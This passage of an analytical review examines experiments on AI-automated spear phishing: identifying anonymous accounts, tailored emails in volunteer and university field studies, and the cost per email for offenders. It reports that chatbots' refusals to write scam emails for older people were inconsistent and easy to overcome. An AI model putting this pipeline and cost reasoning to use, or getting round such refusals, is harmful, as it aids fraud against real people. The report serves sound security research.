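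A second method runs in the other direction, from a known person to their anonymous account, which may suit a scammer who has already chosen a target. It has four steps:

1. A model condenses each account's posts into a list of identifying facts.
2. Software turns each list into a string of numbers, so that similar lists have similar numbers, and retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the target.
3. A model compares those candidates with the target and picks one or none.
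4. A stronger model checks the choice and states how confident it is, and the attacker discards the doubtful matches.

The researchers tried this on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the stated matches were right, the method found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique. It worked much better on people who had written more. Another test matched film fans across Reddit forums using only their opinions about films. With 90% of matches right, the method found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

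Identifying someone through a web search costs $1 to $4, which is 25 to 100 times the four cents for research and an email. If one target in a thousand pays, four cents per target comes to $40 per victim, and one dollar comes to $1,000. A scammer can therefore afford identification for a fraud that takes tens of thousands of dollars from each victim, such as a fake investment, but not for one that takes a few hundred.

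Many scams don't require the target's real name. Reddit and similar sites let strangers message pseudonymous accounts, so a scammer can send a fake offer of debt relief to someone who posts about debt for little more than the price of a draft. Paying to identify the person makes sense only if the scam depends on something the pseudonym hides, such as an employer to impersonate or a relative's phone number.

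## Testing the message: experiments on consenting volunteers

A tailored email that costs four cents is worth sending only if people respond to it. Researchers could test this by sending such emails to real people and counting the clicks, but looking strangers up online and then deceiving them raises ethical problems, which is why the Instagram researchers showed their drafts to a panel instead. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, and his co-authors recruited volunteers and told them only part of the plan. They ran one such experiment each year from 2023 to 2025, the last with the news agency Reuters. The claim that AI now phishes as well as human experts comes from the 2024 experiment.

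### The 2024 experiment

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers around university campuses and messages to university email groups, offering a $5 gift card or donation. On the sign-up form, they asked for each person's affiliation and field and told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails. They didn't mention phishing, or that they would record who opened the links.

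The researchers then split the volunteers at random into four groups:

- The control group received an adapted spam email advertising a research workshop.
- The expert group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion.
- The automated group received emails from the researchers' AI tool. GPT-4o looked each person up on the web, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a message from the resulting profile, and nobody edited it.
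- The last group received emails from the same tool, but two of the researchers first checked the profile and the text and corrected them where they saw a need.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human checks | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

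These rates are per delivered message, because the researchers removed emails that spam filters blocked in trial runs. The intervals, calculated from the counts, show the range of true click rates reasonably consistent with the data.

With only about 25 people per group, the intervals are very wide. Still, the click rate for the automated emails was 42 percentage points higher than for the control email, and even the low end of the plausible range for that difference is about 17 points. The automated emails' rate was about 4.5 times the control rate, as in the Indiana password experiment. The match is probably a coincidence, since the control rate is based on three clicks and the true factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14.

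The emails may have been more persuasive than the rates suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported that only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed the gift card within a week. Some of the others probably never read their email. Among the active volunteers, 44 clicked, a rate of 73%. That figure is too high, though, because someone who read the email, ignored it and forgot about the gift card counts as inactive. An offender pays for unread emails too, so cost estimates should use the lower rates.

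### What the control email offered

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap between 12% and 54% must come from the emails, not from who received them. But the emails differed in more than tailoring. The control email began "Dear Researcher" and advertised an eight-week evening workshop for $320. The expert email and the researchers' published example of an AI email invited the reader to join a research project and asked for no money. Many people would ignore a $320 workshop even if the invitation were tailored to them.

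The control email, as printed, gives a workshop start date of February 1, 2024, but the application deadlines in the other two printed emails are in November 2024. If the researchers sent it in that form, they were advertising a workshop that had finished months earlier. They could have tested tailoring more cleanly by making everyone the same offer and including personal details in only some of the emails.

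Spam filters blocked several of the control texts that the researchers first tried, so they dropped some and reworded the text until every email program they tested accepted it. The filters blocked none of the AI emails. Filters also block many real bulk phishing messages, so the click rate per message sent would be lower than the control email's 12%. The researchers had expected less than 5%.

The volunteers' explanations suggest that tailoring helped make the emails convincing. About 40% of the answers from the two AI groups mentioned personal details as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, since the researchers had to use their own domains. The researchers categorized the answers by discussion and did not check whether independent readers would agree, so these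 percentages are rough.

### Did the AI match the experts?

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the automated emails performed "on par" with those of human experts. Equal click rates in two groups this small are weak evidence of equal skill, because the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be 25 points above or below the expert email's. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a large difference, which was enough for the comparison with the control group. By the same statistical standards, detecting a 10-point difference between two emails with click rates near 54% would take almost 400 people per group.

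The expert email was also a single text for the whole group. It described interdisciplinary projects open to students from any background, so that it would suit a chemist and a business student equally well. The researchers call this semi-personalized because it draws on a general fact about the recipients. The AI emails, which they call hyper-personalized, could mention someone's latest project or collaborators. The experiment therefore compared detailed AI messages with a fairly general human one, and experts who spent half an hour on each volunteer might have done better.

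The same result can also count against personalization. A text that the researchers wrote once got the same share of clicks as 26 emails based on individual research. They note that it worked because all the volunteers had ties to universities, and they doubt it would work on a more varied audience. They are probably right, but an offender can pick an audience with something in common, for example by sending the same fake vacancy to everybody who lost a job at Dana's warehouse, without knowing anything else about Dana.

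The AI also had expert help. The researchers chose the model after comparing several, put a lot of effort into its instructions, and included the same persuasion advice they had followed for the expert email. It is still impressive that the AI matched the expert email with this help, but an offender without that knowledge might get worse results. However, the models date from 2024, and current ones probably need less guidance.

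A formatting mistake also makes the expert group's click rate harder to interpret. The link in the expert email was meant to cover four words, but in 11 of the 24 emails it also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (reported as 72%), compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). Only one person mentioned the mistake. The researchers suggest that the larger link may have been easier to notice, or that the error may have made the email seem more human, but they also say the difference may be due to chance.

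If the mistake helped, the expert email as designed would have had a rate below 54%, and the AI did better than the experts. But a rate based on 13 people could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 64%.

The volunteers also had a fairly good reason to click, since they had signed up for targeted emails from a university project and most of the emails they received were about university projects. This was true in every group, so it probably raised all the click rates without changing their order. The affiliation and field that each volunteer supplied helped only the two AI groups, because the tool used them to find the right person, even among people with common names. An offender who starts from Dana's post has the same information, but one who starts with only a list of email addresses does not.

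### Accuracy, time and price

The researchers rated 51 of the tool's profiles by hand, according to their own summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*. They judged 88% accurate and useful. In another 8%, the tool had found the right person but little useful information, and the remaining 4% (two profiles) contained information about someone else.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments and concern people who are unusually easy to look up. Students and academics often have a department web page or a list of publications, while a warehouse planner may have only one post on a networking site. That is enough for a fake job offer but not for a detailed profile.

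To find out how much time the tool saved, two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four people. On average, research took 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person and writing took 10 minutes and 10 seconds, about 34 minutes in total. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Seymour's "tens of minutes" from 2016. It is also consistent with the 13 minutes that researchers needed to draw conclusions from a Reddit profile, since in that case they already had the comments.

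The price of four cents per automated email doesn't include the 260 hours that the researchers estimate it took to build the tool. Producing an email by hand takes 34 minutes, which costs about $19 at their figure for the average American wage, $34.55 an hour. At their worldwide average of $2.25 an hour, it costs $1.26, about thirty times the price of an automated email.

The paper's other headline figure, a 92% saving in time, is easy to misread. In the results, it describes the emails with human checks, which took 2 minutes and 41 seconds of human work each instead of 34 minutes. In the discussion and conclusion, the researchers apply it to full automation, which takes no human time per email. In their profit model, they assume 4 minutes and 24 seconds for each email with checks, which would make the saving 87%.

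Human checks were hardly worth an offender's time. The AI group with human checks and the one without produced 14 clicks each. The researchers corrected 8% of the profiles and 48% of the email texts, and three quarters of the changes to the texts were minor, such as replacing a word or two. Confirming that an email needed no correction took about a minute, which costs nearly four cents at $2.25 an hour, so reading each email before sending it would roughly double the price. The groups were too small to rule out a real benefit from checking, and for a single wealthy target a few minutes of checking would cost almost nothing compared with the possible takings.

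### The 2023 experiment

A year earlier, emails written by people had clearly outperformed those written by AI. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested four kinds of email on 112 volunteers recruited in much the same way. The human-written emails followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant. Arun Vishwanath, a co-author of both studies, had set out these rules in a book. The researchers published the 2023 click rates as ranges.

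| Email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19–28% | 12% |
| Language model | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Language model with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

In the 2023 experiment, volunteers filled in a form about their hobbies, the brands they had recently bought and the newsletters they received. The researchers used the answers to personalize the emails, and GPT-4 did no research. The 2024 tool started from an affiliation and a field, found the other facts itself, and still got a higher click rate.

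That is real progress in automation, but the table doesn't reliably show how fast the models caught up with the experts. The model's click rate rose by 10 to 24 points, while the experts' rate fell by 15 to 25. Human skill presumably did not decline in a year, but the expert email and the volunteers were both different. The control rate also fell, so the 2024 volunteers may have been less responsive in general, in which case the models improved by more than the raw numbers show. The experiments don't show how much of the experts' drop came from the different email and how much from the different volunteers.

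The researchers also graded the AI emails by how much editing they would need. In 2023, 25% needed none, and the other 75% needed changes to make them credible or relevant. In 2024, 71% needed none. The 2023 shares are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the researchers graded only a few emails.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Heiding and colleagues extended a straight line through the two years' results and predicted that models would soon outperform human experts. The projection is weak evidence because a straight line fits any two points. In a later field experiment with 7,741 people, human-written messages got the most clicks, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, although the AI emails came from small models.

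### Emails to older people

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a 2025 experiment in which reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails aimed at older Americans, then picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. The chatbots often refused at first, but the refusals were inconsistent and easy to overcome. Heiding sent the nine emails to 108 unpaid volunteers who had agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails. The volunteers came from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. About 11% of them clicked.

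Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in total, and that 12 people clicked on one. The 11% is the share of volunteers who clicked. The click rate per message sent, which is the rate needed to calculate an offender's costs, was 4.5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%.

The Reuters article cites Proofpoint, an email security company whose clients send simulated scams to their own employees. Of those emails, 5.8% fooled the recipient. This is a rate per email, so it should be compared with 4.5%, not the 11% that readers are likely to use. By that measure, the older volunteers were no easier to fool than these employees, though the emails and circumstances were too different for a close comparison.

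The emails were also barely personalized, with at most the recipient's name added. Heiding and Lermen describe them as templates, and the one they print in full has a blank for the name, followed by an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Reuters describes two others, about a fake charity for lonely older people and a discount program for seniors. They suit an age group, and neither Heiding and Lermen nor Reuters mentions any research on individual volunteers. The test therefore doesn't show whether tailored messages work on older people.

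The test can't show what AI contributed, because the researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, and a person could have thought of the free coffee. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, and all five came from Meta AI, Grok or Claude. Reuters rightly warns against ranking the chatbots on these results, because their emails told different stories and the numbers were small.

These experiments probably have biases in both directions. The reporters chose the most convincing emails out of dozens, which probably raised the click rate, although a competent scammer would do the same. Heiding and Lermen think participants may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a study on emails and then receive several odd messages within a few days.

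Heiding and Lermen count 12 people as "compromised" for opening a link to a page that explained the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had opened the discount offer and couldn't say why, since he didn't need a discount. The previous Christmas he had gone much further with a real scam, entering his card details to pay a supposed delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge and the scammer got no money.

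### Newer models

The chatbots in the 2025 test were newer than the models in the 2024 experiment, but they did not tailor messages to individuals. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied phone scams through a survey rather than by observing behavior. They had 4,100 American adults hear or read scam calls, and they reported an overall compliance rate of 16.5%.

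Surveys that ask people how they would respond to a message can include far more people than an experiment with live emails, but their answers are a weaker measure than actual clicks. People judging a message for a researcher are paying attention to it, which they may not do when clearing an inbox between meetings.

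## Testing the message: the field experiment on 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in northern Germany, as part of a compulsory training program. Unlike the volunteers in the study by Heiding and colleagues, these employees had not agreed to receive the emails and could not opt out, so the results don't depend on what sort of person volunteers. It is the strongest test so far of whether automated tailoring works on people at work, and it seems to be the only large one that also includes emails tailored by hand.

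The university required a warning, so a week before the first emails went out, every employee received a notice that phishing training was coming, with links to teaching material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The researchers then sent the emails during working hours over two weeks. Clicking the link opened a page that explained the exercise. The researchers counted clicks without recording who had clicked, and they asked nobody for a password or money, so the experiment measures *p* but none of the later steps of a scam.

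### Starting from an email address

The researchers gave their software only an email address. It searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results. One language model extracted information about the address's owner from each page, and another merged the extracts into a profile. A third read the profile and picked the most fitting of twelve invented senders, such as a conference organizer or a training provider. A retrained copy of the third model then wrote the email. Most of the emails were about university matters, such as conference invitations, seminar announcements and proposals to collaborate.

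The researchers ran everything on their own hardware because privacy rules barred them from sending staff data to a commercial AI service. This limited them to small models that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card. They argue that a careful offender would avoid commercial services too. The models they used came out between September 2024 and January 2025, and the best commercial models of the time were much stronger.

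The search found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees, or 52%. The share would probably be lower in the general population, because universities publish staff pages and a work email address usually contains its owner's name.

It is harder to identify someone from a private email address than from a work address. Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, tested a similar program on addresses whose owners' identities she knew. The program listed the right name among its guesses for 91% of internal addresses at Enron, but for only 47% of the outside addresses in the same archive and 56% of addresses from personal websites. It then found the right LinkedIn page in 57% of cases, although 90% of the people in that sample had one.

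### Four kinds of message

Czybik and colleagues had no public information about 3,731 of the employees and so could not tailor emails to them. Instead, they sent each of these employees one of two generic emails, chosen at random. One was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, modelled on earlier training emails. The other was an invitation to a survey about internal communication, picked from three drafts by GPT-4o.

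Most of the 4,010 others received an automated spear-phishing email. The researchers randomly chose 600 to receive one of the generic emails and 100 to receive an email tailored by hand. For each of those 100, a senior researcher with experience in phishing spent five minutes reading up to five web pages on the person and two minutes writing, and used the same invented senders as the software.

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate per message sent | Click rate per message delivered |
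|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The automated emails did much better than the generic ones, and the hand-tailored emails did much better than the automated ones. The hand-tailored emails went to 99 people, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the automated rate.

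### Checking "almost triples"

Czybik and colleagues summarize their result by saying that automated spear phishing almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. They also give an exact factor, 2.74. The conference abstract repeats "almost triples", while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, the summary by the institute where some of the researchers work, puts "three times as effective" at the top and a factor of 2.4 in the text. The counts allow several ratios:

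| Comparison | Tailored | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tailored emails, including those by hand, against all generic emails | 10.8% | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| Automated emails against all generic emails | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| Automated emails, per message sent, against the handwritten generic email, per message delivered | 10.0% | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Automated emails against generic emails, only among people with public information | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

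The factor of 2.74 slightly overstates what the software achieved because it includes the 24 clicks on emails that a person tailored by hand. The institute's 2.4 is probably 10.0% divided by 4.1%, but the first is a share of messages sent and the second a share of messages delivered. Czybik and colleagues also use the number 2.4, but for the advantage of tailoring by hand over automated tailoring.

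The bigger problem is that everyone who got a tailored email had public information online, while 85% of the people who got a generic one had none. Among recipients of generic emails, those with public information clicked more often (32 of 547, or 5.9%) than those without it (112 of 3,106, or 3.6%). People with a web page may be more active at work and read more of their mail, and some of the other addresses probably belong to people who had left or rarely log in.

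The 600 people with public information who received a generic email make a fair comparison possible. The researchers chose them at random, 200 from each of three groups with short, medium and long profiles, so they differ from the recipients of automated emails only by chance. They were too few to compare in small subgroups. Each combination of profile length and generic email had between 83 and 98 delivered messages, and the click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, or three to seven clicks. All together they are enough for an estimate:

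$$\frac{330/3{,}177}{32/547} = \frac{10.4\%}{5.9\%} \approx 1.8$$

The plausible range is about 1.2 to 2.5. The ratio per message sent is 1.9. Automated tailoring therefore very likely raised clicks, and the best estimate is that it nearly doubled them. That is well below the factor of 4.5 in both the Indiana password experiment and the 2024 volunteer experiment.

The automated emails also drew more clicks than the password-reset emails used in two earlier training exercises at the same university, in 2024. In those exercises, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked, about 6% overall. The automated emails got about 1.7 times that rate, though the audiences and dates were different.

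Even the 1.8 figure doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the emails also told different stories. Someone who ignores a password reset may open a conference invitation that contains nothing personal. Among people with public information, the automated emails did 2.1 times as well as the password reset but only 1.5 times as well as the survey invitation, which a model had also written. The survey invitation got only 18 clicks, so the true advantage over it may have been close to zero.

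### Seven minutes or forty-five seconds

The researchers needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to tailor 100 emails by hand, at seven minutes each. The software produced 4,010 in about 50.4 hours on one graphics card, or 45 seconds each. The researchers assumed that an offender would rent the card for $2 an hour, and they paid $20 for web searches:

$$\frac{50.4 \times \$2 + \$20}{4{,}010} \approx \$0.03$$

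The researchers also report a budget of $150 for the 3,310 recipients, or 4.5 cents each, but the difference from their other figure doesn't matter at these prices. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents each with commercial models. The two teams used quite different equipment, and both spent only a few cents per recipient on research and writing combined.

Research, including the search fee, made up about two thirds of that cost. Reading web pages and building profiles took 59% of the computing time. Writing the emails took 22% and cost about half a cent per email.

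The three-cent figure excludes the sender domains, the mailing platform and the work of building the software. It also excludes the time the researchers spent reading every email before sending it. They removed only four for inappropriate content.

Seven minutes per handmade email is far less than the 34 minutes that Heiding and colleagues measured, so automation saves less here than their figures suggest. Those seven minutes cost $4.03 at the American average wage they used and 26 cents at their worldwide average. Handmade emails got more than twice as many clicks per email as automated ones, but each click still cost about $17 at the higher wage and $1.09 at the lower one, compared with 30 cents for automated emails.

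Generic emails are cheaper than the software's tailored ones because they cost almost nothing once somebody has written them. If all 4,010 people with public information had received a generic email, about 214 would have clicked, compared with an expected 400 with automated tailoring. The offender would pay $120 for the 186 extra clicks, or about 65 cents each. That is a good deal for an offender targeting one university, where the number of employees is fixed. An offender with unlimited addresses could get the same extra clicks by sending the generic email to several thousand more people, which is Herley's argument for bulk mail. For that offender, tailoring is worth paying for only if people who click on a tailored email are more likely to lose money afterwards or lose more of it, which the experiment in Braunschweig did not measure.

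### What the 24% for manual work implies

The person writing by hand had the same kind of information as the software and chose from the same invented senders, so the extra clicks must come mostly from how the person used the material. Czybik and colleagues reviewed the automated emails and concluded that the main weakness was the quality of the profiles. They also tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and got better profiles than their small models had produced.

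A stronger model would probably have done better than 10%. Czybik and colleagues go further and treat 24% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. That is harder to defend, because the researcher had only seven minutes per person and a model can read more than five pages. On the other hand, one person with expertise in phishing wrote all 100 emails, and an academic writing to other academics has an advantage that most offenders lack. A bored worker in a scam compound might have done no better than the software.

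In the 2024 volunteer experiment, by contrast, the automated emails did as well as the human expert's. But that experiment used stronger models, and its expert wrote one text for everybody, while the Braunschweig researcher looked up each person. It seems that good models could match a well-written general text in 2024, and that small ones fell short of a skilled person who had done some research on each recipient.

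### Why the researchers call it a lower bound

Czybik and colleagues regard 10% as the least that an offender could expect. They give several reasons:

- They used small models, hardly tuned them, and read only the first five search results. They did not use sites that require a login or special software to read, such as LinkedIn and Facebook.
- They had warned the staff. In another team's field experiment on phishing, people who had received no warning clicked more.
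- The university trains its staff regularly, and many potential victims have had no training.

These are good reasons to expect more clicks elsewhere, but other features of the experiment suggest fewer. The university exempted the sending server from its spam filter, the invented senders suited an academic audience, and the software would have much less information about people without staff pages.

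The evidence on stronger models is also mixed. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, reports a phishing exercise at a professional services firm in which emails personalized by GPT-4o got no significantly better response than those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, the models were given data on each person's demographics and occupation, so they did not have to find people online or pick facts out of messy web pages, which was the weak point in Braunschweig. A stronger model probably helps more with that research than with writing the emails.

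BIFOLD suggests that personalization has a larger effect than the researchers measured. That doesn't follow from the list above, which concerns the number of clicks rather than the gap between tailored and generic emails. Warnings and training teach people to recognize a password-reset email, and the handwritten generic email closely resembled the university's own drills. Untrained people might fall for such an email more often, which would shrink the advantage of tailoring even as both click rates rose. The advantage would grow if stronger models mainly improved the tailored emails. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

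### Fluent writing without tailoring

Language models may also help offenders simply by writing well. To measure this separately from personalization, researchers have sent people human-written and model-written versions of the same generic story. The two generic emails in Braunschweig are a rough test of this, since they told different stories. The model-written email did no better overall (3.7% against 4.1%).

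In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison on 9,129 employees of a large American public university. Lateral phishing means phishing from an account inside the victim's organization, which an offender would first have to hijack. The researchers gave identical instructions to GPT-4 and to a communications professional, then lightly edited the professional's emails so that the sender, subject and urgency matched. The emails bypassed the university's filters.

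| Story | Click rate, human writer | Click rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks for details about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| The university offers glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| A colleague offers a remote job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

These rates are per message sent. GPT-4's rate was slightly higher, entirely because of the eclipse email. Without that story, the rates are 13.1% for the professional and 13.0% for GPT-4. Each writer produced one email per story, so the eclipse result may reflect a good draft from GPT-4 or a weak one from the professional.

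The story and sender mattered much more than the writer. The supervisor email got 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer, a larger effect than any that Czybik and colleagues found for automated tailoring. The email's only fact about each recipient was the supervisor's name, which an offender could have copied from the university's public directory without AI. The 34 people who answered a follow-up questionnaire gave the internal email address as their strongest reason for trusting the message.

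Czybik and colleagues list two larger experiments with model-written templates, neither of which tailored messages to individuals. Weinz and colleagues sent emails to 36,699 people at organizations of different sizes, and the model-written ones sometimes outperformed older formats. Some click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, where a few clicks make up a large percentage. In a 2025 master's thesis at Marquette University, Nathan Sniegowski tested fine-tuned models on 23,743 recipients and judged that the emails often seemed more credible because they were polished and suited the context.

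These results suggest that good prose by itself adds little when the alternative is a competent human writer. But Bethany and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a communications expert, whereas many offenders write in a language they barely know. A model could make a real difference for those offenders, and this comparison can't detect that.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable field experiment with a model released in 2026. *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), a study of how people judge tailored emails, still treats the Braunschweig experiment as its closest counterpart among field experiments.

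The newest live test is a small one in Maroni's thesis, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Of the 28 students who received a personalized email, 8 clicked, compared with 1 of the 27 who received a generic one. That would be a much larger advantage than in Braunschweig, but the groups were not alike. The students in the personalized group had signed up through a form in cybersecurity and machine-learning courses and knew that a message might come. Those in the generic group came from a list supplied by the university's IT department, and their email went out about three weeks later. The ratio between the two click rates is also very uncertain because only one person in the generic group clicked.

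Five of Maroni's 28 emails addressed the student by the wrong name, and none of those five students clicked. Two students wrote back to correct the sender, one about the name and one about an interest that the program had inferred wrongly. Such errors come from the research step, where current models are considerably better than the small ones used in Braunschweig, so 10% probably already understates what automated tailoring can do.

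## Whether more personal detail makes a message work better

In Braunschweig, researching each person cost about two cents. An offender could easily pay to read twenty pages about each person instead of five, but this is only worth doing if the extra facts make people more likely to respond. The first fact or two seem to help a good deal. The evidence that further facts help is much weaker, and a wrong fact can ruin the message.

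### Four levels of workplace detail

The most direct test is *Engineered Persuasion*, by four researchers at Brigham Young University. They recruited 180 working Americans online and asked each for their employer, job title, some responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of personal detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. GPT-4o failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

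| Level | Facts given to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only level 4 clearly differed from level 1, with 2.29 times the odds of clicking (plausible range 1.5 to 3.4). For levels 2 and 3, the difference from level 1 could plausibly be zero, and adding the responsibilities gained nothing. The researchers summarize this as a 28% rise in the odds of clicking with each level, which suggests a steadier climb than the table shows.

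Even at level 4, the gain seems to depend on how the model used the facts. Of the 358 emails, 300 came from a named person and mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of those. By subtraction, they would have opened it in only 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than for emails that mentioned only the employer. Most of those 58 were probably from a department rather than a person. The model chose the senders, so this isn't a fair test of sender type, and 58 emails is a small sample.

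Detail also made people less likely to report the emails. Participants would have reported about 25% of all level 1 emails and 16% of all level 4 emails. If real recipients behave the same way, tailoring saves the offender some of the cost of replacing blocked domains.

### Why these percentages are not click rates

Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. The links didn't work, and the emails appeared in a survey instead of an inbox. Participants had to pick one of four actions, which didn't include ignoring the email, probably what most people do with most phishing. At level 1, participants said they would open 31.9% of the links, about eight times the share of Braunschweig employees who actually clicked on a generic email.

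People's stated behavior may not even correlate with their actual behavior. In *Using phishing experiments and scenario-based surveys to understand security behaviours in practice* (2014), Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues surveyed employees at three organizations, sent them test phishing emails, and found no correlation between the two sets of results. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén looked for the same correlation across published studies and found it in one of three tests.

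The comparison between levels is more trustworthy than the percentages, because each participant judged all four levels under the same conditions. But participants probably paid more attention to a coworker's name than they would in a real inbox. The facts were also better than an offender would usually have, because participants had typed them in themselves a few minutes earlier. The two that made the difference, which colleague someone is working with this month and on what, are the hardest to find, because fewer people post them than post their job title.

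### What the first fact buys

Experiments with real emails mostly compare some tailoring with none. In Flores, Holm and colleagues (2014), *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Target-Related Information in Phishing Attacks*, 5.1% of a sample of 158 employees at five Swedish organizations clicked on a mass email, and 27.2% clicked on one that included information about their organization. An offender would need to look up that information only once for an organization's whole staff. The two emails went out in separate experiments, and if they also told different stories, some of the fivefold increase is due to the story.

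The average gain is smaller. Sommestad and Karlzén collected 48 papers on field experiments in a March 2019 search and compared pairs of emails sent under similar conditions. Adapting the email to the recipients multiplied the response by 1.5, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.0. That is close to the factor of 1.8 from the fair comparison in Braunschweig. Choosing a better story multiplied the response by 5.9, but this overstates the effect, because the researchers looked at the results first and then divided the higher response by the lower one in every pair.

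A message can fit people's situations even if the sender hasn't researched them. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, sent 1,255 students a link to photographs of a New Year's Eve party. The sender and the photographs didn't exist. Twenty percent of those who got the message by email clicked, as did 42.5% of those who got it on Facebook. Of the 117 who later admitted clicking and gave a reason, 27% said the message fitted their situation, and some had been expecting party pictures. The experiment began in the first week of January, so the timing made the message plausible without research into each student.

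This suggests that an offender can use personal facts to choose a better story and sender, without necessarily putting more of those facts in the email. Xu, Singh and Rajivan (2023) came to a similar view in *Personalized persuasion*, based on a simulation in which some participants wrote phishing emails and others received them. Recipients were 2.97 times as vulnerable when the writers had more information about them, and the researchers found that the extra information could lead to impersonations and stories that suited the recipient.

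### The people with the longest profiles

The Braunschweig employees with the most information online clicked least, the opposite of what we would expect if more information made the emails better. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups of roughly equal size by the length of the profile that their software wrote. Short profiles had up to about 360 words, and long ones had at least about 490.

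| Profile | Clicked on the tailored email | Clicked on a generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

The drop from 12% to 6% is far too large to be due to chance. For the people with long profiles, tailored emails did almost no better than one email sent to everyone.

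People with long profiles may simply be warier, or ignore more of their mail. But they clicked on the generic emails, which went to randomly chosen people from all three groups, about as often as everyone else did. This is only weak evidence against general wariness, because it rests on 32 clicks. The true rate for people with long profiles could plausibly be anything from a bit under half the others' rate to nearly double it.

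It also can't detect wariness that is limited to one kind of email. The people with the longest profiles are presumably often established academics, who get a lot of unwanted academic mail similar to the tailored emails. A professor might delete another conference invitation on sight and still fall for a fake password reset.

Czybik and colleagues instead blame the models, which they argue paraphrased more, kept fewer concrete details and drifted off the subject with long profiles. Their measurements support this only partly. The similarity in wording between the source pages and the profile fell from 0.40 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones, but the biggest fall was between short and medium, where the click rate hardly changed. The emails reused 18% of the words in short and medium profiles and 17% of those in long ones. Because a similar share of a longer profile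 is more words, the emails based on long profiles may have contained more of the person's details, not fewer.

Dilution is still plausible, since a small model given a long career to summarize may well write something bland. If that is the main cause, the pattern should fade with current models, which are much better at picking one relevant fact out of a long text. If the cause is professors who are tired of invitations, a better model would help only by using a different pretext. The clicks on the 100 hand-tailored emails might have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't break them down by profile length.

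### What a wrong detail does

A long profile also has more room for mistakes. Czybik and colleagues noticed that their software sometimes blended people with similar names.

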